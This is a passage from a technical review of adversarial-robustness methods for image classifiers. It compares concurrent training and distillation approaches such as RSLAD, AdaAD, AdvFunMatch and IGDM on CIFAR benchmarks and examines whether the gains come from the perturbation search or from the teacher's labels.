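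| Training of WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.50% | 50.72% | 60.76% | 25.74% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.58% | 57.83% | 30.49% |
| Concurrent (standard and robust) | 87.10% | 50.65% | 61.84% | 26.66% |
| Mutual (two robust networks) | 85.00% | 59.02% | 62.28% | 33.64% |

On CIFAR-10, concurrent training is no more robust here than plain adversarial training, and with 1,000 steps it is slightly less robust (50.51% against 50.65%). It is less robust than TRADES by about five points on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy is two to four points higher. These results continue the trend from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10, where the larger network gains less robustness but still gains clean accuracy.

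The table comes from a competing method's paper, which does not report α for the concurrent runs or use AutoAttack. The mutual method also has a stronger classification loss, with an extra term that rewards a wide margin over the highest-scoring wrong class, so the choice of partner does not explain all of its lead.

A further experiment by Liu, Lau and colleagues better isolates the partner's effect. They trained a ResNet-18 with either a standard or a robust partner, which either learned alongside it or stayed fixed, and kept the rest of the loss the same. The networks with a standard partner had high clean accuracy, and those with a robust partner had high accuracy under 100-step PGD. This suggests that a standard partner mainly helps on clean images.

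### The patent application

The patent application for the method, *Method for Training a Robust Deep Neural Network Model*, appeared in June 2021. Its first claim covers training a robust model together with a natural one, without specifying a particular loss or search, so it would describe almost any method that pairs the two. The later claims add the search for disagreement and the two kinds of loss.

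The application also gives each network its own weight, α_G and α_F, whereas the paper uses a single α. If α_F were zero, F would learn only from correct labels and remain a true standard network, while G would still learn from F. Comparing this with the usual setting would show whether G benefits from F adapting to it. Neither document reports this comparison.

### Later pairings

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents the most closely related method, which also trains a standard and a robust network together. Other researchers have tested this method more severely. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 30.56% under PGD, 29.33% under AutoAttack and 29.18% under a stronger attack. Robustness from training with a standard partner therefore need not disappear under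 better attacks.

More recent methods tend to use two teachers that are already trained. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), a standard teacher supplies the student's targets for clean images and a robust teacher supplies those for perturbed images. In concurrent training, by contrast, the target for a perturbed image is the standard network's output on the clean image. *CIARD* (2025) finds that the two teachers' differing aims impede the transfer of knowledge to the student. The conflict that Arani and colleagues hoped to avoid by separating the tasks therefore returns in the student, which has to learn both tasks.

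Other work also trains the networks separately but combines them differently. Generalist++ (2025) trains a network for each task and merges them into one of ordinary size. MixedNUTS (2024) keeps two networks and mixes their outputs for each image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, lists it at 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures are far higher than those of concurrent training, but much of the difference comes from scale, because MixedNUTS combines two much larger networks and its robust one was trained on 50 million extra synthetic images.

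The trade-off that motivated concurrent training has narrowed since 2020 but not disappeared. The concurrently trained ResNet-18 was about 11 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a standard one. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared newer robust networks with standard networks of the same architecture and found gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points at the usual budget.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the gap with a single network, and one of their findings is relevant to the claim that training should push the boundary away from every example. They identified the training images that a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could already push across the decision boundary. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected the robustness of the final ResNet-18, and a suitably small perturbation improved its clean accuracy.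 Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust. Concurrent training attacks every image with the full budget, so it may lose clean accuracy on the images nearest the boundary for almost no gain in robustness.

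## What happens when both networks judge the same perturbed image?

Concurrent training never runs the standard network on a perturbed image. Two distillation methods from 2023, AdaAD and AdvFunMatch, run the student and the teacher on the same perturbed image. They search for the perturbation that makes the two outputs differ most, then train the student to match the teacher on that image. Both methods use a robust teacher, which is often still right on a perturbed image. A standard network is usually wrong on such images, so the results may not hold when the reference network is a standard one.

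### Fixed and moving targets

The closest comparison is RSLAD, which also has a robust teacher but uses only the teacher's output on the clean image. In the table, S is the student, T is the teacher, and x′ is the image the search finds.

| Method | The search maximises | Training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | KL(S(x+δ) ‖ T(x)) | (1−α)·KL(S(x) ‖ T(x)) + α·KL(S(x′) ‖ T(x)) |
| AdaAD | KL(S(x+δ) ‖ T(x+δ)) | (1−α)·KL(S(x) ‖ T(x)) + α·KL(S(x′) ‖ T(x′)) |
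| AdvFunMatch | KL(T(x+δ) ‖ S(x+δ)) | (1−λ)·KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + λ·KL(T(x′) ‖ S(x′)) |

The formulas for RSLAD and AdaAD use the notation of Huang and colleagues, who introduced AdaAD. The important difference between them is whether the teacher receives x or x′.

Huang and colleagues derive their objective from the goal of making the student match the teacher at every point within the perturbation budget around every image. Measuring this directly would mean averaging the divergence between their outputs over a 3,072-dimensional region. They use the maximum divergence instead, which PGD can approximate and which is never less than the average.

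Wu and colleagues arrived at almost the same objective with AdvFunMatch. They started from consistent teaching, the rule in ordinary distillation that teacher and student must always receive identical inputs, down to the same random crop. RSLAD breaks this rule by giving the student a perturbed image and the teacher a clean one. AdvFunMatch extends the rule to perturbations, so both networks receive the same perturbed image.

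The weights α and λ control how much the student learns from perturbed images. Huang and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the clean term. Their student never trains on an unaltered image or a correct label. Concurrent training collapsed at this setting, but here the teacher is fixed, so a student with a constant output would still have a large loss. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which keeps a small clean term.

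### Why a moving target could preserve accuracy

Suppose the teacher assigns "cat" a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% on a perturbed version. RSLAD trains the student towards 90% on both, so its loss reaches zero only if the student's output is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. Ordinary adversarial training also requires a constant output, but at 100% instead of 90%. AdaAD trains the student towards 90% on the clean image and 60% on the perturbed one, so the student's output can change wherever the teacher's does.

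Huang and colleagues consider this demand for a constant output one source of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

A network that gave the right answer for every perturbation within the budget would be perfectly robust there, so a constant output is not a fault in itself. The argument depends on the student being too small to achieve this, so that it loses accuracy elsewhere by trying. A student that copies the teacher's slopes also copies its weaknesses. If the argument is right, AdaAD should improve clean accuracy more reliably than robust accuracy, which is roughly what later tests found.

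### AdaAD's results and later tests

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-20 teacher that has 86.03% accuracy on clean images and 57.71% under AutoAttack. They ran both AdaAD and RSLAD for 200 epochs and, for each method, tested the weights that were most accurate under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
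| Adversarial training | 82.95% | 47.69% |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.21% |
| RSLAD | 83.52% | 48.66% |
| AdaAD | 85.58% | 51.37% |

AdaAD beat RSLAD by 2.7 points under attack and 2.1 points on clean images. With a less robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, it led by 1.6 points under attack and 3.2 points on clean images. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher than RSLAD's, but it was less robust, at 26.74% against 27.77%. On the smaller MobileNetV2, AdaAD led on both measures and both datasets.

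RSLAD's score in this table is suspiciously low, because it is below that of TRADES, which has no teacher. Later tests gave RSLAD higher scores. Lee and Chung repeated the comparison with the same WideResNet-34-20 teacher in 2025 and again in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Li and colleagues included both methods in their 2026 tests of CGARD and tested them with another teacher in *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

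| Test | Teacher | RSLAD | AdaAD | Lead of AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2023 | WideResNet-34-20 | 48.66% | 51.37% | 2.71 |
| Repeat, 2025 | Same | 50.58% | 52.43% | 1.85 |
| Repeat, 2026 | Same | 49.86% | 52.08% | 2.22 |
| CGARD, 2026 | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.49% | 52.02% | 0.53 |
| CARD, 2026 | WideResNet-28-10 | 51.90% | 51.90% | 0.00 |

The lead held up with the original teacher but almost vanished with the other two. Training time may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues mostly followed each method's published settings, which call for 300 passes for RSLAD and 200 for AdaAD. Chance and small differences in set-up also matter at this scale. The group's two papers report AutoAttack accuracies of 47.63% and 49.18% for ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, and that 1.55-point gap is much larger than a half-point lead.

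In the CGARD tests, RSLAD was slightly more robust than AdaAD on MobileNetV2 (50.28% against 49.95%). It was also more robust on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 points with ResNet-18 and 1.4 points with MobileNetV2. AdaAD had higher clean accuracy in all three cases. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) compared the two methods on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of somewhat larger photographs. AdaAD was 6.7 points better than RSLAD on clean images (47.54% against 40.83%) but only 0.4 points better under AutoAttack.

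### How much depends on the teacher

In the broadest comparison, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with 15 robust teachers from RobustBench. AdaAD produced more robust students than RSLAD with every teacher, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, with an average of 1.5.

The choice of teacher mattered much more. Across 15 teachers, the accuracy of students trained with AdaAD ranged from 42.87% to 53.24% under AutoAttack. With three of the teachers, the student was less robust than a network trained by TRADES without a teacher (46.46%). One of those three was the most robust teacher of the 15, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust student had the second least robust teacher, whose accuracy was 56.94%.

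Lee and Chung (2026) trace the failures to teachers that are too confident on images the student cannot learn. They trained 60 robust ResNet-18 networks (six training methods with ten random seeds each) and tested each network at its most robust point in training. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For the much larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be correct and confident on thousands of images that a small student cannot classify robustly. The student can match the teacher on those images only by memorising irrelevant details, which makes it less robust on new images.

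Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network. They also compared two real teachers that differ in confidence. On the hard images, the confident teacher's output had an average entropy of 0.059, which is close to certainty, while the other's was 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. AdaAD students reached 40.51% accuracy under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 52.08% with the uncertain one. By the end of training, the student's robust accuracy had fallen 8.0 points from its peak with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. RSLAD and three other distillation methods showed the same pattern.

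A moving target gives little protection here if the teacher is almost certain of the correct class for every perturbation within the budget. T(x+δ) and T(x) are then both nearly equal to the correct label, so AdaAD, RSLAD and ordinary adversarial training become almost the same method. In Lee and Chung's 2025 tests, ordinary adversarial training ended at 40.85%, very close to AdaAD's 40.51% with the confident teacher.

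This also limits a claim by Huang and colleagues. They found that the student's loss stayed flat around its weights late in training, while it grew sharper in ordinary adversarial training, and they concluded that distillation avoids the late drop in robustness. AdaAD avoided that drop with the teachers they used, but it does not do so with every teacher.

### Widening the search

AdaAD's most striking result comes from using a larger perturbation budget in training than in testing. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and tested every network at 8/255.

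| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student, trained at 8/255 | Student, trained at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.79% | 50.06% | 52.86% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 57.71% | 51.37% | 54.23% |

AdaAD's clean accuracy hardly changed. All the other methods, including RSLAD, TRADES and adversarial training, fell below 60% clean accuracy and below 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

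The difference arises because two networks can disagree on an image that isn't very adversarial. For example, a cat image might be perturbed in two ways, with each network splitting its probability between cat and dog. On image A, the student and teacher both give cat only 20%. On image B, the teacher gives cat 95% and the student gives it 70%.

| | Student's cross-entropy | KL(S ‖ T) |
|---|---|---|
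| Image A | 1.61 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.36 | 0.32 |

An ordinary attack selects A, where the student is badly wrong, while AdaAD's search selects B, where the student is right but less confident than its teacher. Training on A with the correct label would require a much larger correction than training on B with the teacher's output.

This difference matters more with a larger perturbation budget. With a fixed target, the student must still give the original answer at 32/255, where each colour value can move by up to an eighth of its full range in either direction. In AdaAD, the target is the teacher's output on the perturbed image, so if the perturbation lowers the teacher's confidence, the student only has to match that lower confidence.

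The other methods' decline at 32/255 exaggerates AdaAD's advantage, because nobody would choose that budget for them. A fairer comparison uses each method at a budget that suits it. With the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, the best earlier distillation method in the same paper reached 49.85% at 8/255, more than four points below AdaAD's 54.23%. AdaAD also beat the 52.48% that Huang and colleagues give as RobustBench's best ResNet-18 result without additional data at the time.

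The student trained with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher was 1.1 points more robust than the teacher. A student that matched its teacher everywhere within 8/255 would have the same robust accuracy, so this student must have failed to copy some of the teacher's weaknesses. One plausible reason is that a small network trained over a wide region learns the broad shape of the teacher's output and misses narrow spots where the teacher is wrong.

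Lee and Chung kept the search at 8/255 in their 2025 tests, so those tests do not check this result. AdvFunMatch is a partial check because it also enlarges the budget, though by less.

### AdvFunMatch's training and results

Before each search, AdvFunMatch draws a random amount between 0 and 6/255 and adds it to the usual 8/255. The search then takes two steps of 8/255. Wu and colleagues chose the upper limit by comparing four values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

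| Largest extra budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.93% | 51.47% |
| 4/255 | 86.97% | 52.17% |
| 6/255 | 86.58% | 52.40% |
| 8/255 | 86.42% | 52.36% |

A wider search again makes the student more robust, but the gain stops at about one point, and clean accuracy falls by more than a point. Huang and colleagues gained nearly three points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The two set-ups differ in the teacher, the number of steps and the use of random budgets, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

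The teachers were exceptionally strong. For ResNet-18 students, Wu and colleagues used WideResNet-28-10 networks that other researchers had trained with 20 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 teacher has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% under AutoAttack. The students trained only on the original datasets, so they benefited from the generated images indirectly, through the teacher's outputs. For MobileNetV2 students, the teachers were the authors' own best ResNet-18 networks. In the main results, the first figure in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack:

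| Student and dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | RSLAD | AdvFunMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.58 / 46.25% | 82.35 / 48.35% | 84.91 / 49.03% | 86.58 / 52.40% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.61 / 23.77% | 56.20 / 24.27% | 60.78 / 26.97% | 64.30 / 28.80% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 78.37 / 42.47% | 78.08 / 45.09% | 84.31 / 49.12% | 87.49 / 53.37% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 54.93 / 22.29% | 55.34 / 21.85% | 60.16 / 26.55% | 66.13 / 29.64% |

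AdvFunMatch leads on both measures in every row. The generated images do not explain its lead over RSLAD, which had the same teachers, though they may explain part of its lead over TRADES and adversarial training. The extra budget does not explain the lead over RSLAD either, since AdvFunMatch without that budget was still 2.4 points more robust on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. But Wu and colleagues ran each older method with its own code and settings, so other training details also differ. The comparison does not include AdaAD.

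The MobileNetV2 students are more robust than the ResNet-18 students, although MobileNetV2 is usually the weaker network. The MobileNetV2 students had teachers that were less robust but closer to them in size, which fits Lee and Chung's finding that the most robust teacher is often not the best one.

### Strong augmentation and longer training

Wu and colleagues' best result, 58.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.08% on clean images, came from training for 1,000 passes on heavily altered images. To the standard random crops and horizontal flips, they added CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and AutoAugment, which applies transformations chosen by an automated search. Each image received one or the other at random.

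These additions raised the ResNet-18 student from 52.40% to 56.71% after 300 passes, and the longer training added another 1.6 points. Most of the improvement over the main table's results therefore comes from the augmentation. Robustness did not decline late in training, even after 1,000 passes.

Heavy augmentation normally does little for adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found that adding AutoAugment alone to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.17 points. They suggest that the labels are the cause, since a heavily altered image may no longer deserve 100% confidence in its original class, and that a teacher can give it a more suitable soft label.

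They also say that data augmentation helps AdvFunMatch more than it helps earlier distillation methods, but their AutoAugment figures do not support this. RSLAD gained 3.26 points, from 49.03% to 52.29%, while AdvFunMatch gained 3.00, from 52.40% to 55.40%. The benefit seems to come from having a teacher label the augmented images, not from the same-input search. RSLAD might also have gained from CutMix and 1,000 training passes, so the 58.30% result does not show how much the search contributes.

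### Training time

The time each search step takes adds up over a full training run. At the speeds Lee and Chung measured in 2025, 200 passes would take about 18 hours with RSLAD and almost a week with AdaAD.

AdvFunMatch saves time by searching for each perturbation in two steps instead of ten. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, generating the perturbations for all 1,000 passes takes about 26 hours on Wu and colleagues' graphics card. The shorter search makes the student somewhat less robust. With no extra budget, a ResNet-18 student reached 51.47% accuracy under AutoAttack with two steps and 52.53% with ten.

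These times exclude training the teacher. A ten-step attack on WideResNet-28-10 takes 399 seconds per pass on the same card, and the CIFAR-10 teacher trained for 2,400 passes. Even if each pass contained only as many images as CIFAR-10's training set, the attacks alone would take 11 days. Distillation takes little compute only for someone who can download a suitable teacher, as all of these researchers did.

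### Where ResNet-18 stands in 2026

Recent methods mostly add to AdaAD. Park and Min applied its search only to images that the teacher classifies correctly before perturbation, which raised the ResNet-18 student of the WideResNet-34-20 teacher from 51.37% to 52.34%. IGDM (2025) adds a loss term that compares how the two networks' outputs change between opposite perturbations, so the student learns the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs.

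CARD lets the student improve the teacher. After ordinary distillation, Li and colleagues freeze the student and search for the perturbation δ that maximises KL(S(x) ‖ T(x+δ)). The student's output is constant during this search, so it is a fixed-target attack on the teacher, although they call it discrepancy maximisation. They retrain the teacher on the images found, then train the student for another 30 passes with the retrained teacher. Adding CARD to the combination of AdaAD and IGDM raised ResNet-18 from 52.65% to 53.10%.

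The table compares these results with older ones for networks of about the same size. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Year of result | Generated images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGARD | 2026 | None | 52.46% |
| CARD with AdaAD and IGDM | 2026 | None | 53.10% |
| AdaAD, best of 15 teachers | 2025 | None | 53.24% |
| AdaAD with IGDM, best of 15 teachers | 2025 | None | 53.45% |
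| AdaAD, trained at 32/255 | 2023 | None | 54.23% |
| AdvFunMatch, 1,000 passes | 2023 | Teacher only | 58.30% |
| PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench | 2021 | 100 million | 58.50% |

PreActResNet-18 is a close variant of ResNet-18. None of the 2026 students is as robust as the one Huang and colleagues reported in 2023, and the differences among the first four rows are small enough that they could come from the teacher and the training run. Generated images make a larger difference than any change to the search, whether the small network trains on them itself or learns from a teacher that did. Network size matters even more. The most robust teacher in Lee and Chung's tests, at 73.71%, has 366 million parameters, compared with 11 million for ResNet-18.

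## Does the gain come from the perturbation or from the second network's labels?

A second network can change the perturbed images, if it takes part in the search, and the targets that the trained network learns for those images. Most methods change both. RSLAD uses the teacher's output on the clean image in its search and its training loss, and AdaAD replaces it in both places with the teacher's output on the perturbed image. If AdaAD produces a more robust student, either replacement could be the reason.

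The answer affects how long training takes. A ten-step search through a large teacher takes most of AdaAD's training time, while computing the teacher's label takes one forward pass. If the labels produce the gain, an ordinary attack on the student is enough.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Separating the two effects takes four training runs, because the second network can be used in the search for adversarial examples, in the training targets, in both, or in neither. The baseline uses an ordinary attack and targets that don't come from the second network. Changing only the targets measures the effect of the labels, and changing only the search measures the effect of the perturbation. Changing both shows whether the two effects add up.

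All four runs need the same second network, perturbation budget, number of search steps, training length and rule for choosing which weights to test. Each also needs several random seeds, because two runs of the same method can differ by a point or more.

Concurrent training doesn't allow this comparison, because α changes both the search and the training target. Arani and colleagues did not report attacking with the correct label while training on the mixed one, or the reverse.

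In same-input training, the target is the teacher's output on the image the search finds, so changing the search can also change the label. The teacher might give "cat" 60% on one perturbed image and 95% on another. An experimenter comparing searches can therefore hold the labeling rule fixed, but not the labels themselves.

The search also needs to match the training loss. Adversarial training uses the image with the highest training loss. A same-input search finds that image if the student is trained to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image, but generally not if the target is the teacher's output on the clean one. Changing only the search or only the target can therefore break the match.

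### Changing only the search

Wu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with the same teacher, training loss and perturbation budget (8/255), and changed only how they searched for adversarial images. The training target was always the teacher's output on the resulting image.

| Search | Steps | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
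|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the student | 10 | 85.42% | 48.99% |
| Fixed-target search | 10 | 84.99% | 49.58% |
| Same-input search without the teacher's gradient | 10 | 84.36% | 49.96% |
| Same-input search | 10 | 86.67% | 52.53% |
| Same-input search without the teacher's gradient | 2 | 81.50% | 44.81% |
| Same-input search | 2 | 87.93% | 51.47% |

The three ten-step searches that didn't use the teacher's gradient gave results within a point of one another. Each attacks only the student, and they differ only in the label they use: the correct class, the teacher's output on the clean image, or the teacher's latest output on the perturbed image. Passing the gradient through the teacher added another 2.6 points, so that gradient accounts for most of the 3.5-point gap between the ordinary attack and the full same-input search.

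With two steps, cutting the gradient lowered robust accuracy by 6.7 points and clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Each step is 8/255, large enough to change the teacher's output considerably. A search that treats that output as constant probably moves in a poor direction and has no later steps to correct it.

Wu and colleagues report one figure per search and don't report the variation between seeds. The gaps of 2.6 and 3.5 points are larger than the usual differences between runs, but the 0.6-point gap between the ordinary attack and the fixed-target search is not.

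Their other results give a rough measure of the labels' effect. These students all trained on images from an ordinary ten-step attack:

| Target for the perturbed image | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 46.25% |
| Correct label, smoothed | 46.99% |
| Teacher's output on the clean image | 49.18% |
| Teacher's output on the perturbed image | 48.99% |

Smoothing spreads half of the probability evenly over the ten classes, which gives a soft label without a second network. It raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points, while the teacher's outputs raised it by 2.7 to 2.9. Most of the labels' effect therefore seems to come from the information in the teacher's output rather than from the softness of the label. But the comparison is loose, because the result for the teacher's output on the clean image comes from ARD, an early distillation method with its own code and settings. Some of the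 labels' effect may also come from the generated images that the teacher trained on.

On these figures, the teacher's labels add 2.7 points to ordinary adversarial training, and the same-input search adds another 3.5. But Wu and colleagues measured the search's effect only on students trained to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image, and the search maximises the same loss that this training minimises.

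### The same search with other targets

*MMARD* tested the same-input search with training losses that do not match it. AdaAD uses the same search, although the paper does not compare its method with AdaAD. *MMARD* used the search to perturb images for three older distillation methods, which kept their own losses. ARD and RSLAD train the student towards the teacher's output on the clean image. IAD does too, but it relies more on the student's own output on the clean image when the teacher is unsure of the correct class on the perturbed one. All the students were ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

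| Training loss | Original search | AutoAttack, original search | AutoAttack, same-input search | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Ordinary attack | 49.19% | 49.78% | +1.86 points |
| IAD | Ordinary attack | 49.10% | 49.46% | +2.21 points |
| RSLAD | Fixed-target search | 51.49% | 51.71% | +1.00 points |

Robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could be chance in single runs. Clean accuracy rose by more. This would be expected if the same-input search often stops at images the student already classifies correctly, because training on milder perturbations usually reduces clean accuracy less.

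*MMARD* also has its own training loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image and adds a term that compares how each network's clean and perturbed outputs lie relative to the correct label. Without the added term, the method is essentially AdaAD, and the student reached 52.05% robust accuracy. So between RSLAD and AdaAD, changing the search raises robust accuracy from 51.49% to 51.71%, and then changing the training loss raises it to 52.05%.

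Changing the loss changes more than the label, because RSLAD also trains on clean images and this version of *MMARD* does not. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, varied the weight of the clean-image term in AdaAD on CIFAR-100. Giving it a quarter of the total weight lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.82% to 27.42%. Dropping the clean-image term could therefore account for the whole 0.34-point gain from changing the loss.

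The reverse swap, which kept *MMARD*'s loss but used RSLAD's fixed-target search, clearly lowered robust accuracy, as it did in the AdvFunMatch experiments. Searching for images on which the two networks disagree thus helps a good deal when the student learns the teacher's output on those same images, but hardly at all when it learns the teacher's output on the clean images. The perturbation therefore has no fixed share of the gain, because its effect depends on the labels used with it.

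However, going from RSLAD to a same-input method gained much less in *MMARD* (0.6 points) than in AdvFunMatch (3.5 points). One likely reason is that the best student in *MMARD* has almost caught up with its teacher, so it has little left to learn from any search. The student has 52.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and its teacher has 53.08%, while the AdvFunMatch teacher has 67.31%.

*MMARD* instead attributes the benefit to finding images nearer the teacher's decision boundary, where labels carry more information. It argues that a robust teacher's output on a clean image is far from that boundary, so a search that uses the teacher's output on the perturbed image should get closer to it. The paper illustrates this with diagrams but does not measure the distances. In the linear example, the same-input search moved away from the reference network's boundary, so the explanation cannot hold for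 every pair of networks.

### Matching slopes without the search

AdaAD's search helps the student copy how the teacher's output changes around an image. Lee and colleagues put this information directly into the training loss. Their method, IGDM, takes a perturbation δ, measures each network's logits at x+δ and x−δ, and penalises the distance between

S(x+δ) − S(x−δ) and T(x+δ) − T(x−δ)

If the teacher's logit for "cat" is 5 at x−δ and 3 at x+δ, while the student's is 4 and 1, the teacher's logit falls by 2 and the student's by 3. The penalty then pushes the student towards a smaller fall, but it does not require the two networks' logits to agree.

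If a network is almost linear near x, the difference between its two outputs is approximately its gradient multiplied by 2δ. The perturbations change throughout training, so matching these differences gradually matches the gradients. Lee and colleagues tested the linearity assumption by adding random noise of up to 8/255 to images. The non-linear part made up 1.2% to 1.6% of the output of three robust teachers, but it kept growing during standard training. The method therefore suits a robust teacher better than a standard reference network.

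They then removed the teacher from AdaAD's search and used an ordinary attack on the student instead. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack for three teachers, each identified by its own accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training loss and search | Teacher at 30.57% | Teacher at 38.83% | Teacher at 39.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD, same-input search | 27.81% | 28.06% | 26.89% |
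| AdaAD, ordinary attack | 26.57% | 25.62% | 23.37% |
| AdaAD with IGDM, same-input search | 28.87% | 30.32% | 29.22% |
| AdaAD with IGDM, ordinary attack | 28.12% | 29.34% | 28.94% |

Without gradient matching, removing the teacher from the search lowered robustness by 1.2 to 3.5 points. This agrees with the AdvFunMatch result, which came from another dataset and other teachers. With gradient matching, removing the teacher lowered robustness by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. Students trained with gradient matching and an ordinary attack were more robust than AdaAD's students in all three cases. With the 38.83% teacher, each pass through the training data took 3.4 minutes, compared with 10.6 for AdaAD.

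So the search is one way to teach the student the teacher's local behaviour, and a richer training target can teach most of the same behaviour. The two overlap because, for a small perturbation δ, the distance between the networks' outputs at x+δ is at most their distance at x plus the difference between their gradients multiplied by δ. Lowering the output distance at x and the gradient difference leaves less disagreement for a search to find. Lee and colleagues ran a 20-step same-input search on trained students with the 38.83% teacher, and it reached a distance of 0.253 for AdaAD and 0.186 after they added gradient matching.

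They also tested whether the teacher's slopes matter or whether any pressure towards a flat output would help as much. Their control replaced the teacher's difference with zero, so the penalty only discouraged the student's output from changing. Added to ARD, this penalty gave between 25.05% and 25.98% accuracy under AutoAttack across seven weights, compared with 24.77% without it and 28.79% with the teacher's real differences. Clean accuracy fell to between 47.61% and 57.73%, while it stayed at about 61.6% with the real differences. The attack was ordinary throughout, so most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the information in the target.

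An even simpler combination used an ordinary attack, the correct labels and the teacher's gradients, but not the teacher's output as a target. It reached 29.16% with the 38.83% teacher, about one percentage point above AdaAD. Ordinary adversarial training reached 18.86% in the same tests. That baseline is suspiciously low, probably because the network lost robustness late in training. Liu, Kuang and colleagues measured 24.88% at the best point in training and 19.59% at the end. Lee and colleagues also tuned the weight of the gradient term separately for each method and teacher, while the older methods kept their published settings.

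### How dependable the combined gain is

Comparing AdaAD with RSLAD when both have the same teacher shows the size of the two changes' combined effect, but cannot separate them. The table gives AdaAD's lead over RSLAD, in points of accuracy under AutoAttack, in the CGARD tests by Li and colleagues and in tests by Lee and colleagues with three other teachers. A minus sign means that RSLAD was more robust.

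| Dataset | Teacher under AutoAttack | Tests by | Lead with ResNet-18 | Lead with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.33% | Li and colleagues | +0.53 | −0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.94% | Lee and colleagues | +0.66 | +0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.73% | Lee and colleagues | +2.03 | +0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.19% | Li and colleagues | −0.20 | −1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | Lee and colleagues | +0.87 | −1.82 |
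| CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | Lee and colleagues | +1.30 | −2.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.18% | Lee and colleagues | +1.62 | −2.08 |

With ResNet-18, AdaAD usually leads, and its lead grows with the robustness of the teacher. This supports the idea that the gains in *MMARD* were small partly because its teacher was weaker. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, AdaAD loses every comparison by 1.4 to 2.4 points. RSLAD's longer training could account for some of the difference, but RSLAD trained both students for longer, so this cannot explain why only MobileNetV2 does worse with AdaAD.

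With the 38.83% teacher, adding IGDM's gradient matching to AdaAD raised the MobileNetV2 student from about 23.8% to 27.43%. The student could therefore learn more of the teacher's local behaviour than it had from AdaAD's search and labels, which is evidence against the idea that MobileNetV2 is too small to follow how a large teacher's output changes. Whatever the cause, the same-input approach does not reliably bring a gain, even when the teacher is robust.

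### Two images and two labels

In CGARD, the student and the teacher each have their own perturbed image, x_S and x_T, and the teacher's cross-entropy on x_T may not exceed its value on the clean image. Li and colleagues justify this restriction with a bound on the teacher's margin m, which is the lead of the correct class's logit over the next highest. A cross-entropy of c guarantees

m ≥ −log(eᶜ − 1)

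A cross-entropy of 0.5 thus guarantees a margin of at least 0.43, and one of 0.1 a margin of at least 2.25. If no logit can change by more than L per unit of perturbation, changing the teacher's answer on an image with margin m takes a perturbation of at least m/(2L). A lower cross-entropy therefore guarantees a larger minimum distance from the teacher's boundary. The bound describes how stable the teacher's answer is, but does not show that a small student learns more from a stable answer.

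In training, the student's output on x_S has two targets:

0.3·KL(T(x_T) ‖ S(x_S)) + 0.7·KL(T(x_S) ‖ S(x_S))

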